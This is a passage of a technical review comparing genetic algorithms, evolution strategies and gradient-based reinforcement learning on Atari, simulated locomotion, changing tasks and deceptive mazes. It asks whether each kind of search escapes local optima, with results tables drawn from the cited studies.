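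The best example of an escape comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, trained with DDPG, a gradient method for continuous actions. With no noise, or with noise in the actions, the robot learned to flip onto its back and wiggle forwards, and never improved on this. With parameter noise, it first learned the same gait but then found a better one. All versions used Adam, so Adam's momentum was not enough to get the others out. Nobody examined the weights to confirm that the wiggling policies were at a local optimum of the return. If they were, a gradient method escaped it once it had different experience to learn from.

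Parameter noise also helped when rewards were rare, though not always. DDPG learned to succeed on sparse versions of CartPole and MountainCar only with parameter noise. With the other kinds of noise, it never found any reward to learn from. On a sparse HalfCheetah task, DDPG found the reward but never learned to get it reliably, and on a task where a swimming robot collects targets, every version failed. Plappert and colleagues conclude that one has to test the benefit case by case.

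### A simpler evolution strategy gets stuck too

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a strategy from the 1970s. In each round, it makes 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, plays one episode with each, and moves the network to a weighted average of the best 50. It uses neither Adam nor momentum. After the longer training, they ranked the three runs of each algorithm on each game and compared them in pairs. The old strategy was significantly better than OpenAI's ES in nine of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in seven, so the success of ES on Atari doesn't seem to depend on Adam's momentum.

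Both strategies often stopped improving for long periods. In most Seaquest runs, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned to accelerate and stay in the middle of the road, bouncing off any car in its way. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe these behaviours as local optima that are easy to reach and hard for ES to leave. They based this on the learning curves and on watching the agents play, and did not test small changes to the weights.

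Their results on Qbert suggest another way that training could stall. Their agents always take the action with the highest output, so a small weight change affects an episode only if it changes which action that is. After the shorter training period, all six Qbert networks scored exactly the same in each of 30 test episodes. For a policy like this, the return stays constant over a range of weights and then jumps. A run can stay at the same return for a long time because no mutation has changed an important action, even if no region of lower return separates it from a better policy.

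Training on Qbert also produced two strange solutions. In one, the agent lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the board. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy earn it a new one, and it keeps repeating this. In the other, the agent finishes the first level and triggers a bug in the game that brings in nearly a million points. The network that found the bug averaged 263,242 points but scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes. The other two runs of the same strategy averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

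If a benchmark had included only the first run, one lucky discovery would have made the old strategy look vastly better than OpenAI's ES, whose best Qbert run scored 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained on unclipped rewards, which makes a search more likely to pursue rare large payoffs like this one.

### Later gradient methods on the games that the GA won

If gradient methods were permanently stuck on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, improved versions of them should have stayed stuck too. Rainbow, a 2017 agent, adds six improvements to DQN, including a form of parameter noise. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, trains a family of policies by backpropagation. Some policies give more weight to distant rewards than others, and the more exploratory ones get extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

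| Game | GA, 1 billion frames | GA, 6 billion frames | Rainbow | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 4,536 | 6,220 | 9,591 | 541,281 |
| Skiing | −6,502 | −5,541 | −12,958 | −4,203 |
| Venture | 969 | 1,422 | 6 | 2,624 |

Rainbow had already beaten the GA's Frostbite score by the time the GA results came out, using only 200 million frames. Skiing and Venture remained difficult. As Such and colleagues noted, the GA's Skiing score was better than every DQN variant's in the Rainbow comparison. Agent57 later beat the GA on all three games and was the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

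Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames for this, far more than the GA. But in 2022 DeepMind described a successor, MEME, that passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. On Skiing that benchmark is about −4,337, a score the GA hadn't reached after six billion frames. In 2025 *Nature* published a paper on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. By then, Atari comparisons were typically between gradient-trained agents, over 57 games.

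These agents show that gradient methods can get past whatever limited the 2015 version of DQN on the three games that the GA won. They don't show where DQN got stuck, or whether it was at a local optimum. Agent57 changes the objective by adding rewards for exploration, and a local optimum of the game score may not be a local optimum of the new objective.

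## Locomotion, changing tasks and later comparisons

On Atari the GA and ES each did better on some games, but on simulated walking the GA was far slower than ES. Such and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot whose network receives 376 numbers about the body and sets 17 joint torques. The robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and loses it for using energy and for hard impacts. In the median of five runs, the GA took about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000 points, the score at which the task counts as solved, while ES took about 100. This surprised Such and colleagues because GAs had done well on robot control before, although those networks had at most 1,560 weights and this one had 167,000. They could not explain why the GA was so slow.

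ES learned to walk competently much sooner than the GA. The GA should have beaten ES if the main difficulty in this task were local optima that only a jump can cross. So either no local optima stood in the way of ES, or its smoothing removed them.

The GA may climb slowly. Its mutations had σ = 0.00224, and the best 5% of each generation became parents. On a straight slope with no noise in the scores, the new parents lie on average 2.06σ, or about 0.0046, further uphill than the networks they came from. A whole mutation is about 0.92 long, so only 0.5% of the movement is useful, and a steeper slope doesn't increase the distance climbed per generation. Larger mutations would climb faster on a straight slope, but Lehman and colleagues found that they spoil too many of the offspring on this task. ES can use a larger σ, and its learning rate sets its step length separately.

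### How hard are the walking benchmarks?

The humanoid is one of several simulated bodies used as standard test tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies on these tasks instead of deep networks. In a linear policy, each action is a weighted sum of the observations, so a body with 376 inputs and 17 torques needs 6,392 weights. Their method needed about as little simulated experience as the best existing methods, and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method.

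Sigaud's (2022) survey, *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search*, describes this method as a finite-difference algorithm and a simplified relative of evolution strategies. Despite its name, it is different from the random search used in the Atari comparison. Like evolution strategies, it follows a slope, so its success is not evidence that a search can escape local optima by jumping.

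If a linear policy can walk, a good score on these tasks is weak evidence that a method can get past local optima in a large network. The linear policy's success doesn't show that large networks have no such optima, because hidden layers change the return landscape.

Mania and colleagues' method needed so little computation that they could repeat each task with hundreds of random seeds and many settings. Results varied a lot between runs. In the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they warned that the common way of evaluating methods on these tasks is too optimistic, even though their own method did well under it. With this much variation, a comparison of five runs is unreliable, although luck is unlikely to explain a 15-fold difference in the median.

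### Gradient-free first, gradients later?

Such and colleagues wondered whether it might be better to start training with gradient-free search and switch to a gradient method later. If random changes are good at finding a promising region and gradients are good at climbing within it, combining the two should work better than using either alone.

Martínez and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training networks with ES and then using the weights to initialise DQN or PPO. This helped only on Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. DQN reached a competitive score much faster there when its hidden layers started from an ES policy. Starting from ES brought little or no benefit on Breakout and the MuJoCo tasks.

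ES alone did not have the expected early lead either. On Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, DQN reached an average of around 30 points. ES levelled off near 1.5 when it learned from the screen, and near 4 when it learned from the game's 128 bytes of memory. On HalfCheetah, PPO learned about 20 times faster than ES, but it failed to converge on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one. ES was slower but more stable, and solved every MuJoCo task except Walker2d.

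The Breakout result is weak evidence about local optima because the ES runs were so small. Martínez and colleagues used 50 perturbed copies per update for a network of about 850,000 weights. Even if reward changed linearly with the weights, the estimated gradient would have a correlation of at most about 0.008 with the true one. They also used σ = 0.2, which makes each perturbation about 184 long, or seven times the length of the starting weight vector in the larger 2017 Atari network. Most of the copies were probably too damaged to play, so we would expect a flat learning curve whatever the shape of the reward landscape.

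PPO's failures are just as hard to interpret. The listed settings include a store of old experience and dozens of gradient updates per simulation step. These are typical of algorithms that reuse old data, whereas PPO normally discards its data after each batch. With 8,192 simulations running in parallel, each one lasted only 800 steps on Hopper and 960 on Walker2d, less than one full-length episode. The same settings were good enough for HalfCheetah but may not have suited Hopper and Walker2d.

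The handover to PPO could hide a real benefit, because Martínez and colleagues started PPO's critic from random weights. The critic's early forecasts of the return are wrong, so PPO's first updates could ruin a good policy before those forecasts improve. One could test this by training the critic on the ES policy's experience before letting PPO change the policy. None of these experiments tests whether a GA's jumps would be useful early on, since ES follows a slope.

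The evidence for the reverse order is somewhat better. In *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with PPO and then switched to ES for the last part of the budget. They compared this with PPO alone on three tasks, with nine runs each and the same total number of steps. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the success rate was 67.2% for PPO alone, 73.7% with ordinary ES and 85.0% with a version of ES that draws its noise from a triangular distribution, which sets a maximum change for every weight. On a drawer-opening task, PPO alone succeeded 67.0% of the time and the triangular version 97.8%.

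Ordinary ES may not have helped, because the estimated probability that one of its runs beats a PPO run was 56% (confidence interval 40% to 71%). Hirschowitz and Ramos credit the advantage of triangular noise to its limited range. But at the same σ, its standard deviation is at most 41% of normal noise's, so the copies also stayed closer to the original network. In either case, smaller perturbations worked better, whereas one would expect larger ones to work better if ES were helping PPO by reaching across wide gaps. A less noisy gradient estimate near the end of training would explain the improvement just as well.

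### Combining selection with gradients

Both kinds of search can also run at the same time. ERL (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) evolves a population of policies with a GA while DDPG trains a separate policy on the experience that the population collects. ERL periodically copies the DDPG policy into the population, where its offspring spread if it scores well and selection removes it otherwise.

Pourchot and Sigaud (2018, *CEM-RL*) replaced the GA with the cross-entropy method (CEM), a relative of ES. CEM draws ten networks from a normal distribution and uses the best five to set the mean and spread of the next distribution. In CEM-RL, five of the ten networks also take gradient steps with a shared critic before the test episodes. The table gives final scores averaged over ten runs. CEM-TD3 is the version that uses TD3 as its gradient method.

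| Task | CEM | TD3 | CEM-TD3 | ERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 9,630 | 10,725 | 8,684 |
| Hopper | 1,055 | 3,355 | 3,613 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 928 | 3,808 | 4,711 | 2,188 |
| Ant | 487 | 4,027 | 4,251 | 3,716 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 63 | 75 | 350 |

CEM-TD3 beat both CEM and TD3 on every task except Swimmer, within a million simulation steps. Pourchot and Sigaud trained ERL for two to ten million steps, depending on the task. ERL is at a disadvantage because it uses the older DDPG, but CEM-RL with DDPG also beat it on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

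Having several learners doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Pourchot and Sigaud removed CEM and trained five TD3 policies by gradient alone, with a shared critic. This version scored 2,056 on Hopper, well below ordinary TD3, and roughly matched TD3 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

The hybrids can work without jumping out of local optima. Sigaud points out that a policy gradient method applies its estimated gradient without checking that the policy has improved. Selection adds that check and discards policies that a bad step has made worse. This protects against noise and cliffs as well as local optima, even if every improvement comes from the gradient steps.

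ERL's population also became very uniform. In about 55% of the populations during a run, pairs of members shared, on average, more than 80% of their weights. On HalfCheetah, the DDPG policy was the best member 80% of the time, so the GA often contributed little. Sigaud notes that ERL's crossover and mutation can also make a good policy's offspring lose its behaviour.

Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, is the one task in the table where gradients made results worse. CEM scored more than five times as much as TD3, and ERL did well only because selection rejected the DDPG policy 76% of the time. Pourchot and Sigaud think the most likely explanation is a deceptive gradient, one that leads away from good policies. That would support the claim that gradient methods get stuck where gradient-free methods do not.

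But they did not examine the weights where TD3 stopped, and the two methods had different objectives. CEM ranks networks by undiscounted return, while TD3 used γ = 0.99, so, as with DQN on Skiing, a low score doesn't show that TD3 was stuck. Running TD3 with γ much closer to 1 would be a simple test. CEM's score on Swimmer also depended on the network, falling by 60% when ReLU units replaced tanh.

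### When the task changes

A change of task can leave a well-trained agent stuck in a local optimum. For example, if an agent has learned to get a car up a hill by rocking it back and forth, and someone then swaps the controls, what it learned now makes it do the wrong thing.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Eleni Nisioti and colleagues, 2026) compared ES, a GA, PPO, three variants of PPO for changing tasks and a population of PPO learners on sequences of 20 tasks, without telling any method when the task changed. Across 18 combinations of environment and type of change, the GA learned the new tasks best in ten. ES had the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones in eight, and no gradient method was clearly ahead in any. The GA forgot more than ES in all 18.

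The result most relevant to the jumping hypothesis comes from reversing the order of the actions on MountainCar and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Only the GA fully learned both orders. ES learned one order and kept to it. PPO, one PPO variant and the population of PPO learners did the same on MountainCar.

ES stalled after the reversal because nearly all its perturbed copies failed. On MountainCar, every policy that fails to reach the flag gets the minimum score of −500, and when the returns are equal, the weighted average of the copies gives no direction for improvement. The GA needs only one offspring that reaches the flag. It rescores every parent in each generation, so the old parents also drop to −500 and the successful offspring replaces them.

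Once the controls change, the old solution has the lowest possible score, so mutations cannot lower it further. The search therefore escapes a plateau rather than crossing a valley of lower scores.

The GA's larger mutations (σ = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for ES) don't explain the difference. Nisioti and colleagues repeated the test with values from a tenth to ten times the original. The GA relearned both orders every time, even with σ = 0.05, while ES stayed frozen at every σ that allowed it to learn. They attribute the GA's success to the wide spread of its population, which they say lets GAs escape local optima. They cite Such and colleagues for this claim, but Such and colleagues had offered escaping local optima only as one possible explanation.

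A GA may not be needed to get off this plateau. In the tests by Oller and colleagues, about one small random network in 1,000 scored better than −149 on MountainCar. If that rate applied here, a batch of 512 random networks would have about a 40% chance of containing one, and 200 batches almost certainly would. Restarting ES or PPO from the best network found would then be enough. Nisioti and colleagues did not include such a restart as a control.

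They also had to modify the GA for MountainCar. They judge every population by a single network whose weights are the average of its members' weights. With the plain GA, this network failed in half of the runs even when the task didn't change, although the best member reached the flag. The modified GA shrinks its mutations when the average network falls behind, but still mutates a quarter of the offspring at full σ to keep exploring.

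The GA did much worse on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent has to choose correctly at all 12 steps to get any reward. Each new task shuffles which action is correct in each cell. An agent acting at random succeeds once in 4,096 episodes on average, so it would find the reward about 75 times in the roughly 307,000 episodes each task allows. The GA found the new route after only 11% of the task changes, and a version that also favours networks that behave differently from the rest found it after 57%. A GA whose population has settled around an old solution can therefore search less effectively than an agent acting at random.

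### Populations of PPO learners

A population doesn't help if all its members become alike. Nisioti and colleagues trained eight PPO learners in turn, and every ten updates the worst copied the weights of one of the best. Within a few tasks, all eight learners were nearly identical.

This population still learned new tasks better than ordinary PPO on Acrobot and MountainCar when each task shifted the agent's sensor readings. On a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best of the PPO versions, ordinary PPO scored 0.44 on Acrobot and the population scored 0.96. But the eight learners shared one training budget, so each made an eighth of the usual updates. A single PPO learner that also made an eighth of the updates scored 1.00 on Acrobot. On MountainCar, the same reduction raised a single learner's score from 0.68 to 0.88, while the population scored 1.00. Most of the population's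 advantage over ordinary PPO therefore came from making fewer updates.

This also weakens the case that PPO was at a local optimum. PPO got stuck with 1,500 updates per task but kept learning with about 190, which indicates a problem with how it trains. One possible cause is the growing share of its hidden units that were almost always inactive. A mutation can reactivate a ReLU unit that never responds, but PPO can't, because no gradient passes through the unit.

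### Equal steps, unequal training

Nisioti and colleagues match the number of simulated time steps, which they describe as matching compute. In each CartPole task, for example, ES and the GA each get 200 generations of 512 networks, with three episodes of up to 500 steps per network. PPO gets 1,500 updates, each from 2,048 parallel simulations of 50 steps. Both budgets come to 153.6 million steps. This prevents any method from winning just because it had more experience of the task, but it ignores the extra computation PPO needs for backpropagation.

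Giving each method the same number of steps can still favour one of them. Random guessing often solves CartPole within a few dozen attempts, so 153.6 million steps give PPO a lot of time to lose its ability to learn. HalfCheetah favours PPO instead, because its episodes are long and its budget is smaller. ES and the GA got only 16 generations per task, while PPO got 2,400 updates. The humanoid results suggest that a GA would need more than 16 generations to learn to run.

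The gradient methods scored higher on HalfCheetah, with and without changes of task. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good solutions on HalfCheetah are finely tuned, and that gradient methods can climb narrow peaks that ES smooths away. The small number of generations is at least as plausible an explanation. Without changes of task, PPO and most of its variants also collected the most reward on the classic control tasks and on a navigation task. The GA's advantage on Acrobot and MountainCar therefore appeared when the task changed, not whenever a gradient method learned the task from scratch.

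The largest networks, with 1.1 million weights, learned 20 physics puzzles from images. When each puzzle was a separate task from the start, ES matched the best method on half of them. The GA was slower and scored lower, but on one puzzle it was the only method to collect any reward.

### How much room there is around a solution

Nisioti and colleagues also measured how much noise they could add to a trained network before it stopped working. They added random noise to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, and recorded the noise level at which half of 64 noisy copies no longer solved the task. On the classic control and navigation tasks, the typical ES network tolerated 3.9 times as much noise as the typical PPO network, and the typical GA network 2.3 times as much.

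The ES result agrees with the humanoid test of Lehman and colleagues, but in that test the GA's networks were more fragile than those of a policy gradient method. Mutation size (σ) may explain the difference. The GA used a σ of 0.5 on most of the small control tasks and 0.00224 on the humanoid, and a lineage survives only if it can withstand its own mutations. On MountainCar, where the modified GA had reduced σ to 0.00001, its networks tolerated only about a third as much noise as PPO's.

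When a wide region of weights solves one task, it is more likely to overlap with the region that solves the next, which makes the change of task easier to handle. Across methods and tasks, this overlap correlated at 0.77 with the balance between learning and remembering. A wide region doesn't help when the two regions are far apart, which may be why ES did so well on most changes but so badly when the actions were reversed.

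### Jumping against smoothing

The same paper's most direct test of the jumping hypothesis uses artificial landscapes with no agent. The main one has two weights and two tasks that alternate every 100 generations. Each task has three peaks of its own and a slightly higher one that both tasks share. Regular ripples across the landscape create local optima at the points of a grid. When the ripples are set to their greatest depth, the score between neighbouring optima is zero, so a method has to cross these gaps to reach the shared peak.

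With σ = 0.2, the GA reached the shared peak at every ripple depth, while ES got stuck once the ripples were deeper than half the maximum depth. With the deepest ripples, ES succeeded at σ = 0.4, but at σ = 0.8 only four of 24 runs ended on the shared peak, because the wider search blurred that peak together with its neighbours. The GA succeeded at every σ from 0.2 upwards. In two dimensions, a GA can therefore jump between local optima that stop ES.

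Nisioti and colleagues then gave the landscape 128 weights and varied how many had ripples. The remaining weights had no effect on the score. The table shows how many of 24 runs ended on the shared peak, with σ = 0.4 for both methods.

| Ripple depth | Method | 2 rippled weights | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | ES | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.4 | GA | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
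| 0.8 | ES | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.8 | GA | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | ES | 24 | 24 | 24 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | GA | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The GA's advantage disappears once enough weights affect the score. A mutation changes all the weights, and each rippled weight that moves off its grid point lowers the score. With 32 rippled weights, even the best offspring usually scores lower than its parent, and a larger population helped only a little. ES does better because, as in the experiments of Dailey and colleagues, the loss in score is about the same for every copy and hardly affects their ranking.

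The number of weights alone therefore doesn't determine whether jumping works. A GA could still suit a network with four million weights if the return depended on only a few directions in weight space, as it may on some Atari games. Nisioti and colleagues mutated the GA networks from their main experiments, and the offspring performed clearly worse only on HalfCheetah. Typical mutations also damaged the GA's networks on the humanoid. The GA could have needed 1,500 generations to learn to walk because the return was sensitive to many weights, although nobody has yet counted how many.

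## Tasks with misleading rewards

On the Atari games and walking tasks, nobody knew whether a method with a low score had stopped at a local optimum. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a task with a known trap. They use a deceptive reward, where pursuing short-term increases leads the agent away from the best behaviour, and put a dead end where the reward leads. They can then see which methods stay in the dead end and which get out.

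Most of these tasks are mazes. The agent's reward rises as its straight-line distance to the goal falls, but walls block the direct route, so it has to move away from the goal first. A policy that goes only part of the way round the walls scores less than one that waits in the dead end. A dead end in the maze makes a local optimum in parameter space likely but doesn't prove that there is one, because a tiny weight change might alter one turn and send the agent along a completely different route.

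### The Image Hard Maze

Such and colleagues built a task of this kind, the Image Hard Maze, in which a small wheeled robot has 400 time steps to get from the bottom left corner to a goal. A network with more than four million weights receives the current overhead image of the maze, at 84 × 84 pixels, and the three previous images, and sets the robot's speed and rotation. The maze is deterministic, so a network can't get a high score by luck.

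They ran the GA ten times with a population of 20,000. They also ran a version that selects for novelty and ignores the reward.

| Method | Where the robot ended up |
|---|---|
| GA selecting for reward | in a dead end called Trap 2 |
| ES | near a narrow corridor by Trap 1 in eight runs, in Trap 2 in the other two |
| DQN | in Trap 2 |
| A2C | stuck in another part of the maze |
| GA selecting for novelty | at the goal |

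This GA had a better chance of jumping than the one on Atari because its mutations were 2.5 times as large (σ = 0.005) and it made 20 times as many offspring. The extra offspring alone would let it cross a gap 5σ wide in one direction about once every 175 generations instead of every 3,500. It still got stuck, probably because leaving Trap 2 requires a long detour, so a single mutation would have to change several of the robot's turns at once.

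ES had a different problem. Such and colleagues believe it stalled at the corridor because too many of its noisy copies hit the walls, which lowered the average return that ES maximises. The GA did significantly better because it needs only one offspring to get through. Selection has an advantage over averaging here, but ES's own smoothing created the obstacle, not the misleading reward. The two ES runs that passed the corridor ended in the same trap as the GA.

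DQN and A2C received a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, which gave them more information than the other methods but did not remove the trap. Such and colleagues don't know why A2C, which often visited Trap 2 early in training, ended up elsewhere.

### When a GA does get out

The results are more favourable to the GA on the control tasks of Ma and colleagues, where doing nothing is a local optimum. They gave TRPO, a GA and their own tree search over mutations the same number of simulated steps. The table shows the average return of the best policy each method found with its best settings. Reaching the goal earns 1 in the first three tasks and 1,000 in the last three.

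| Task | TRPO | GA | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.0 | 0.593 | 0.772 |
| Mountain Car | 0.0 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.022 | 0.233 | 0.562 |
| Ant | −14.3 | 35.0 | 741 |
| HalfCheetah | −1.90 | −2.98 | 161 |
| Hopper | −1.48 | −2.46 | 544 |

A run on the first three tasks can score at most 1, so these averages mean that the GA reached the goal in at least 12 of 20 runs on Acrobot, 19 on Mountain Car and 5 on Bipedal Walker, while TRPO almost never reached it. On these tasks, the GA succeeded where a gradient method stayed at a known local optimum.

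The GA may not have had to escape that optimum, though, because each run started with 100 to 1,000 random networks, and some of them may have been outside the valley around the do-nothing policy. Ma and colleagues found that the GA got stuck when all its parents were in that valley, and they often blame a poor set of starting networks. From there, offspring that move in the right direction score lower than offspring that stay still, so selection removes them. Starting TRPO from the best of 1,000 random networks would have been a useful control.

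The tree search mutates networks in the same way as the GA, with the same limit on how much a mutation can change a network's behaviour, but it chooses parents differently. It rates each branch of the family tree by the best return found there, plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that branch. Sooner or later it comes back to low-scoring branches that a GA would have dropped for good. On the last three tasks it often reached the goal, while the GA almost always failed. The GA's main weakness was therefore its choice of parents, since similar mutations were enough for the tree search. (The tree search was sensitive to its settings, however. On Ant, changing how quickly the tree widens cut its average from 741 to −16.5.)

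### Selecting for new behaviour

Novelty search changes the choice of parents more radically. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a deceptive objective can prevent a search from ever reaching it, and that the search should reward new behaviour instead. The original Hard Maze, which they used to demonstrate this, gave the robot a few radar readings and needed only a network with tens of connections. In the image version, the method works as follows:

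1. Play an episode with each network and summarise what the robot did in a behaviour description, b(θ). In the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. Compare the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier networks, and find the k = 25 nearest ones, b₁ to b₂₅.
3. Calculate the network's novelty as the average distance to them:

   N(θ) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(θ), bⱼ).

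4. Make the most novel networks the parents, and mutate them as in the ordinary GA.
5. Add each network's description to the archive with a probability of 1%.

Once many networks have finished in Trap 2, any other network that finishes there gets a very low novelty score. A network that gets halfway round the detour has few neighbours, so it becomes a parent even though it is further from the goal. The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already explored.

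Both versions of the GA used the same mutations and population size, so the selection criterion must explain why only one of them reached the goal. Novelty search removed the fitness valley because it no longer penalised networks for moving away from the goal, and small mutations were then enough to carry the population all the way round.

Pure novelty search ignores the reward even where it is useful, while quality-diversity methods use both novelty and reward. The best known of these methods, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviour descriptions into cells and stores the highest-scoring network found in each. It repeatedly picks stored networks at random, mutates them, and keeps an offspring if its cell is empty or if it beats the network already there. A network halfway round the detour competes only with others that finish in the same place, so the high-scoring networks in the trap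 can't eliminate it.

### Adding novelty to an evolution strategy

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether novelty also helps ES. They compared ordinary ES with three variants:

- NS-ES follows the estimated slope of novelty and ignores reward.
- NSR-ES gives reward and novelty equal weight.
- NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, shifts weight to novelty when progress stops, and shifts it back when the return rises again.

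In one experiment, a simulated humanoid faced a small three-sided enclosure and was rewarded for distance travelled forwards. With ES, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. NS-ES avoided the trap but made slow progress. NSR-ES did significantly better than both, and NSRA-ES did best. With NSRA-ES, the humanoid walked into the enclosure at first, but the algorithm then increased the weight on novelty until the humanoid got out.

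All three variants still follow a slope, so they count as gradient methods under the strict definition. A gradient method can therefore escape a trap like this if it does not maximise reward alone. The variants also trained five policies at once, while ES trained one, and Conti and colleagues did not test how much this contributed to the improvement.

Without the enclosure, seeking novelty was a disadvantage. ES scored significantly higher than NS-ES and NSR-ES, and about the same as NSRA-ES. More surprisingly, NS-ES learned to walk without using the reward. It measured novelty by the humanoid's final position, and walking is the easiest way to reach a new position.

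Weighting reward and novelty equally doesn't always work, either. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) reports that NSR-ES got stuck in the trap of a maze for a four-legged robot. On a humanoid task with a U-shaped wall, the same paper's combination of MAP-Elites and ES got round the wall only when some updates optimised for reward and others for novelty.

### Novelty on Atari

Conti and colleagues also compared the methods on 12 Atari games. In preliminary experiments, ES seemed to have converged too early on five of them. These are the median scores of five runs on those five games:

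| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 872 | 806 | 877 | 906 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Qbert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |

NSR-ES beat ES on all five games, although the improvements on Beam Rider and Freeway were tiny. It scored lower than ES on six of the other seven games, and both scored zero on the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge. One would expect this pattern if novelty helps a search escape local optima but otherwise wastes effort.

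In Seaquest, the ES agent again never came up for air, whereas NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs. NSRA-ES stayed stuck because it could change its weighting only every 50 generations, by 0.05 at a time, so after 200 generations it still mostly followed the reward. When Conti and colleagues shortened this interval to ten generations, NSRA-ES matched NSR-ES. DQN, which does not use novelty, scored 4,163 in the same comparison, so this local optimum does not stop every gradient method.

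Frostbite is relevant to the jumping hypothesis because it was the game on which the GA made most of its progress after the first generation. NSRA-ES scored 3,785 there, not far below the GA's 4,536, although it used about twice as many frames. A method that follows a slope closed most of the gap between ES and the GA once it was also rewarded for new behaviour, so the GA's lead over ES is not good evidence that a search has to jump.

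### A reward-seeking population is not enough

Using a population is not enough by itself to escape these traps. In *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025) trained a four-legged robot to get through a maze, with 20 runs per method. The score is minus the final distance from the goal. A GA that selected for reward ended up almost exactly as far from the goal as TD3, a gradient method, with median scores of −15.82 and −15.87 respectively.

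PGA-MAP-Elites, which adds TD3's gradient steps to MAP-Elites, reached −3.83. On a smaller maze, with a network of only 30 weights, MAP-Elites reached the goal by mutation alone, while the ordinary GA got stuck at −12.11. Diversity therefore helps even without gradients. It also helped on the DeepSea task, where the GA recovered from far more of the task changes when it selected for novelty as well.

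More recent work tends to compare diversity-seeking methods with one another. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) tests six methods on deceptive mazes. These include novelty search, MAP-Elites and versions that search several mazes at once. All six search for new behaviour, so the comparison doesn't test whether reward alone would have been enough.

### Gradient methods can explore too

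On the Image Hard Maze, Such and colleagues compared a GA that had an exploration method with versions of DQN and A2C that had none. They acknowledge that adding one might have made DQN and A2C perform just as well. The usual method is an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, like the one Agent57 gets for reaching unfamiliar situations.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple exploration bonus called RND. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict its output for whatever the agent sees. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. With RND, an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that several kinds of bonus let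 Rainbow reach at least 2,500 points on this game, and one reached 5,000 within 200 million frames. The ES variants of Conti and colleagues had scored zero after about two billion frames.

However, Montezuma's Revenge is hard mainly because its rewards are rare, and a bonus that helps an agent find rare rewards may not get it out of a trap. In *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues (2020) tested this on three tasks. Point-Maze and Ant-Maze reward closeness to a goal, and Ant-Trap rewards a four-legged robot for running forwards when it starts facing a dead end. Their method, QD-PG, stores networks in a MAP-Elites grid but never mutates them at random. It updates half of the networks it picks with policy gradient steps on the task's reward, and the other half with gradient steps on a diversity reward, which grows with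 the agent's distance from positions that earlier networks visited.

| Method | Point-Maze | Ant-Maze | Ant-Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −129 | −35 | 1,131 |
| TD3 with CEM (CEM-RL) | −312 | −26 | 977 |
| RND | −102 | −31 | 1,014 |
| QD-PG | −24 | −1 | 1,540 |
| QD-PG, reward steps only | −128 | −59 | 1,139 |
| QD-PG, diversity steps only | −36 | −59 | 1,014 |

These are medians of five runs, and a score above −10 counts as solving Ant-Maze. TD3 went straight into the dead ends, and adding a reward-seeking population (CEM-RL) didn't help. RND's bonus wasn't enough either. QD-PG succeeded on all three tasks, although it learned only from gradients. The version of QD-PG with only reward steps failed. It still had a grid full of different networks, but nothing pushed them towards new behaviour.

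QD-PG also needed far less experience than the evolution strategies. It reached the goal of Ant-Maze after 84 million steps, while NSRA-ES needed 21 billion, about 250 times as many. One reason is that QD-PG can learn from every step of an episode, whereas an evolution strategy gets only one return and one behaviour description from each 3,000-step episode.

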